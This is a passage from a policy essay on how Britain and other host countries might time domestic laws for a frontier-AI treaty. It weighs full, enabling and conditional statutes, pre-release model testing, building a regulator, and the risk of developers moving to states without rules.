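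Voluntary access has failed before. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. At the July 2026 hearing, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan replied that AISI had carried out a "pretty full set" of evaluations.

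With a statutory right to test, Britain could make a developer choose between accepting the test and giving up its British customers. Giving testing and regulation to separate bodies, as the outline bill for Britain does, would ease the officials' fear, though companies would still expect the two bodies to talk to each other.

The EU will soon provide better evidence about Reynolds's prediction. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation and fine developers that refuse. If American companies keep releasing their best models in the EU, the prediction will look weaker, although the EU is a much larger market and harder to leave.

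### Reasons not to wait

Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Governments do this with many imports, such as medicines and aircraft. Regulators have to approve them, and foreign manufacturers accept this because they want the sales. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, used the same two comparisons on 5 December when she called for independent testing before release.

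Britain has limited bargaining power because it accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, and drug companies sometimes launch later in smaller markets. But some developers may want rules. Andy Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI laboratories had said "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They may have meant international rules rather than a British law, so this only mildly supports Byrne. Byrne's point also covers only sales, while a treaty might have to control models that a company trains and never sells.

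A second reason to start early is that regulators take years to build. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already existed and had been preparing for years when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the Act's first duties on illegal content did not become enforceable until March 2025. A frontier AI regulator would start with less in place. AISI has the expertise, but its budget is £80 million a year, while Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion.

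A treaty may also leave states little time to prepare. AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development. It believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. If a government began hiring inspectors only after signing a treaty, the models could change several times before the inspectors were ready.

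Developers might also move to states without rules. A government could delay a strict law for fear of losing investment to its neighbours, but if every host does this, developers will always have somewhere to move to. An industry can move within months. China forced out its Bitcoin miners in 2021, and Kazakhstan's share of the world's mining power rose from about 8% in April to 18% in August, according to Cambridge researchers. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and did not bring in a licensing law until 2023.

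AI companies would find it harder to move, because they need very large buildings, fast networks and chips that often require an export licence. Light rules don't seem to drive developers out either. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. A treaty that banned large training runs would give companies a far stronger reason to leave, so the risk of them moving to a host state without a law would be greatest just as the treaty began.

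### Full, enabling and conditional statutes

A government that decides to act early can choose when to impose duties. It could pass a full statute, which takes effect straight away, or an enabling act, which lets ministers make the rules later. It could also pass a conditional statute, which contains the complete rules but brings them into force only when the treaty binds the country.

A full statute would probably take longest to pass, because companies will resist a duty they must meet next year more strongly than one that may never apply. It also puts access at risk, to the extent that Reynolds is right. But it lets Parliament examine the whole system, gives the regulator experience, and allows other governments to watch the regulator inspect companies instead of relying on a promise. If no treaty comes, the country still has a domestic safety law, but its companies bear costs that foreign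 competitors may avoid.

Detailed statutes can also be hard to correct. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* found the EU's framework so heavy and politically difficult that adjusting it to new evidence had already proved hard. A country that passed a full law in 2027 might have to amend it if the treaty used a different method of counting compute.

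An enabling act is short and can pass quickly, but the government still has to write the regulations. The UAE took almost five years to issue them for its data-protection decree. Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act, an outline law for self-driving cars, in May 2024, and the government expected to put it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

Parliamentary scrutiny is weakest when an act lets ministers ban unlicensed training by regulation. MPs can approve or reject most British regulations but cannot amend them, and the Commons last rejected one in 1979. Other countries would learn little from such an act, since ministers could choose not to impose the ban. If no treaty came, the act would cost almost no money, but ministers would still have a broad power that they could use for something else. Parliament could limit this danger by making the power expire after a few years.

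Britain has tried something close to a conditional statute. In 1998 Parliament passed the Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act to carry out the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never taken effect because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several have not, including the United States and China. In 2001, with the 1998 act not yet in force, Parliament made causing a nuclear explosion an offence under an anti-terrorism law. Australia also passed a test-ban act in 1998, but had to amend it in 2003 before any of it could take effect without the treaty, and selected provisions did so in 2004.

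An AI treaty could stall in the same way if it needed American or Chinese ratification. A conditional statute should therefore let its parts take effect separately and let Parliament activate them by a vote if the treaty never enters into force.

Reynolds's argument has little force against a conditional statute. No developer would withhold a model from Britain today because of a duty that might begin in 2029, and the United States could hardly object to duties that would start only after it had accepted them too. The statute would also help British negotiators, who could show other governments exactly what Britain would do once they joined. Those governments would find this more convincing if the duties started automatically than if ministers chose the date.

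The drawback of legislating early is that Parliament would be writing rules for a treaty whose terms nobody knows. The main offence, the right of entry and the appeals would probably suit most versions, but regulations would have to set the threshold later. MPs might also pay less attention to duties that nobody has to meet yet. A statute that takes effect only when the treaty does would not train anybody in the meantime, so the national authority should start work immediately with a small staff.

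| | Full statute | Enabling act | Conditional statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to pass, but working before the treaty begins | Quick to pass, with regulations still to write | Fairly slow to pass, but can start with the treaty if an authority exists |
| Parliamentary scrutiny | Thorough | Weak on the details | Thorough on paper, though MPs may pay less attention |
| Credibility with other parties | High, because they can see enforcement | Low until regulations exist | Fairly high if the start is automatic |
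| Cost if no treaty comes | Costs for companies and some risk to access, but a working safety law | Little money, but a broad power left with ministers | Drafting time and a small staff |

### Which form suits which host?

Britain should choose a conditional statute because it depends heavily on foreign models, has a small market, and usually passes its implementing law before ratifying a treaty. The national authority and its power to share information could start at once, while licences and offences would take effect only once there is a treaty.

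The right to test models is harder to time, because Reynolds objects to it most. Parliament could start it either with the treaty or when the EU, Japan and Australia all had an equivalent rule in force. A developer that refused testing would then have to give up several large markets instead of one. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish, and this would be a fairly safe way to do it.

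Canada also has a testing institute, a small market and a strong dependence on American models. A conditional statute would suit it too, and would give the federal government time to agree with the provinces on who regulates data centres.

Japan and Australia are already preparing full statutes for services and have little reason to stop. Neither country's plan includes licensing for training, so each could add conditional licensing provisions. South Korea already has a full statute and could pass its licensing amendments now, to take effect with the treaty.

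The Gulf states need full decrees for their data centres before the largest sites open. A conditional decree would add little, since a ruler could issue the same text in the week the treaty began. The regulations under an enabling decree might take years to follow. These countries lack an experienced regulator, and a regulator gains experience only by enforcing rules. Registering chips and keeping records would also be cheaper to arrange during construction. If each government feared losing customers to the others, the three could agree on a common starting date.

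An enabling act could be enough for Singapore. Its trade-control law already works through lists that officials update, and it has the staff to write regulations quickly. Malaysia could put a similar power into its planned AI Governance Bill, which would be easier than finding time for another bill. Any provisions on land would have to wait for the treaty, because the federal parliament's power to legislate on land would come from it. India could begin without a new act, by extending the customer records that data centres keep to cover chip use.

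A country with no frontier AI has little to gain from legislating before the treaty has a text. Once there is a text, the country could pass the treaty body's short model law before ratifying, with an automatic start date, so that it does not become another party with a national authority but no law.
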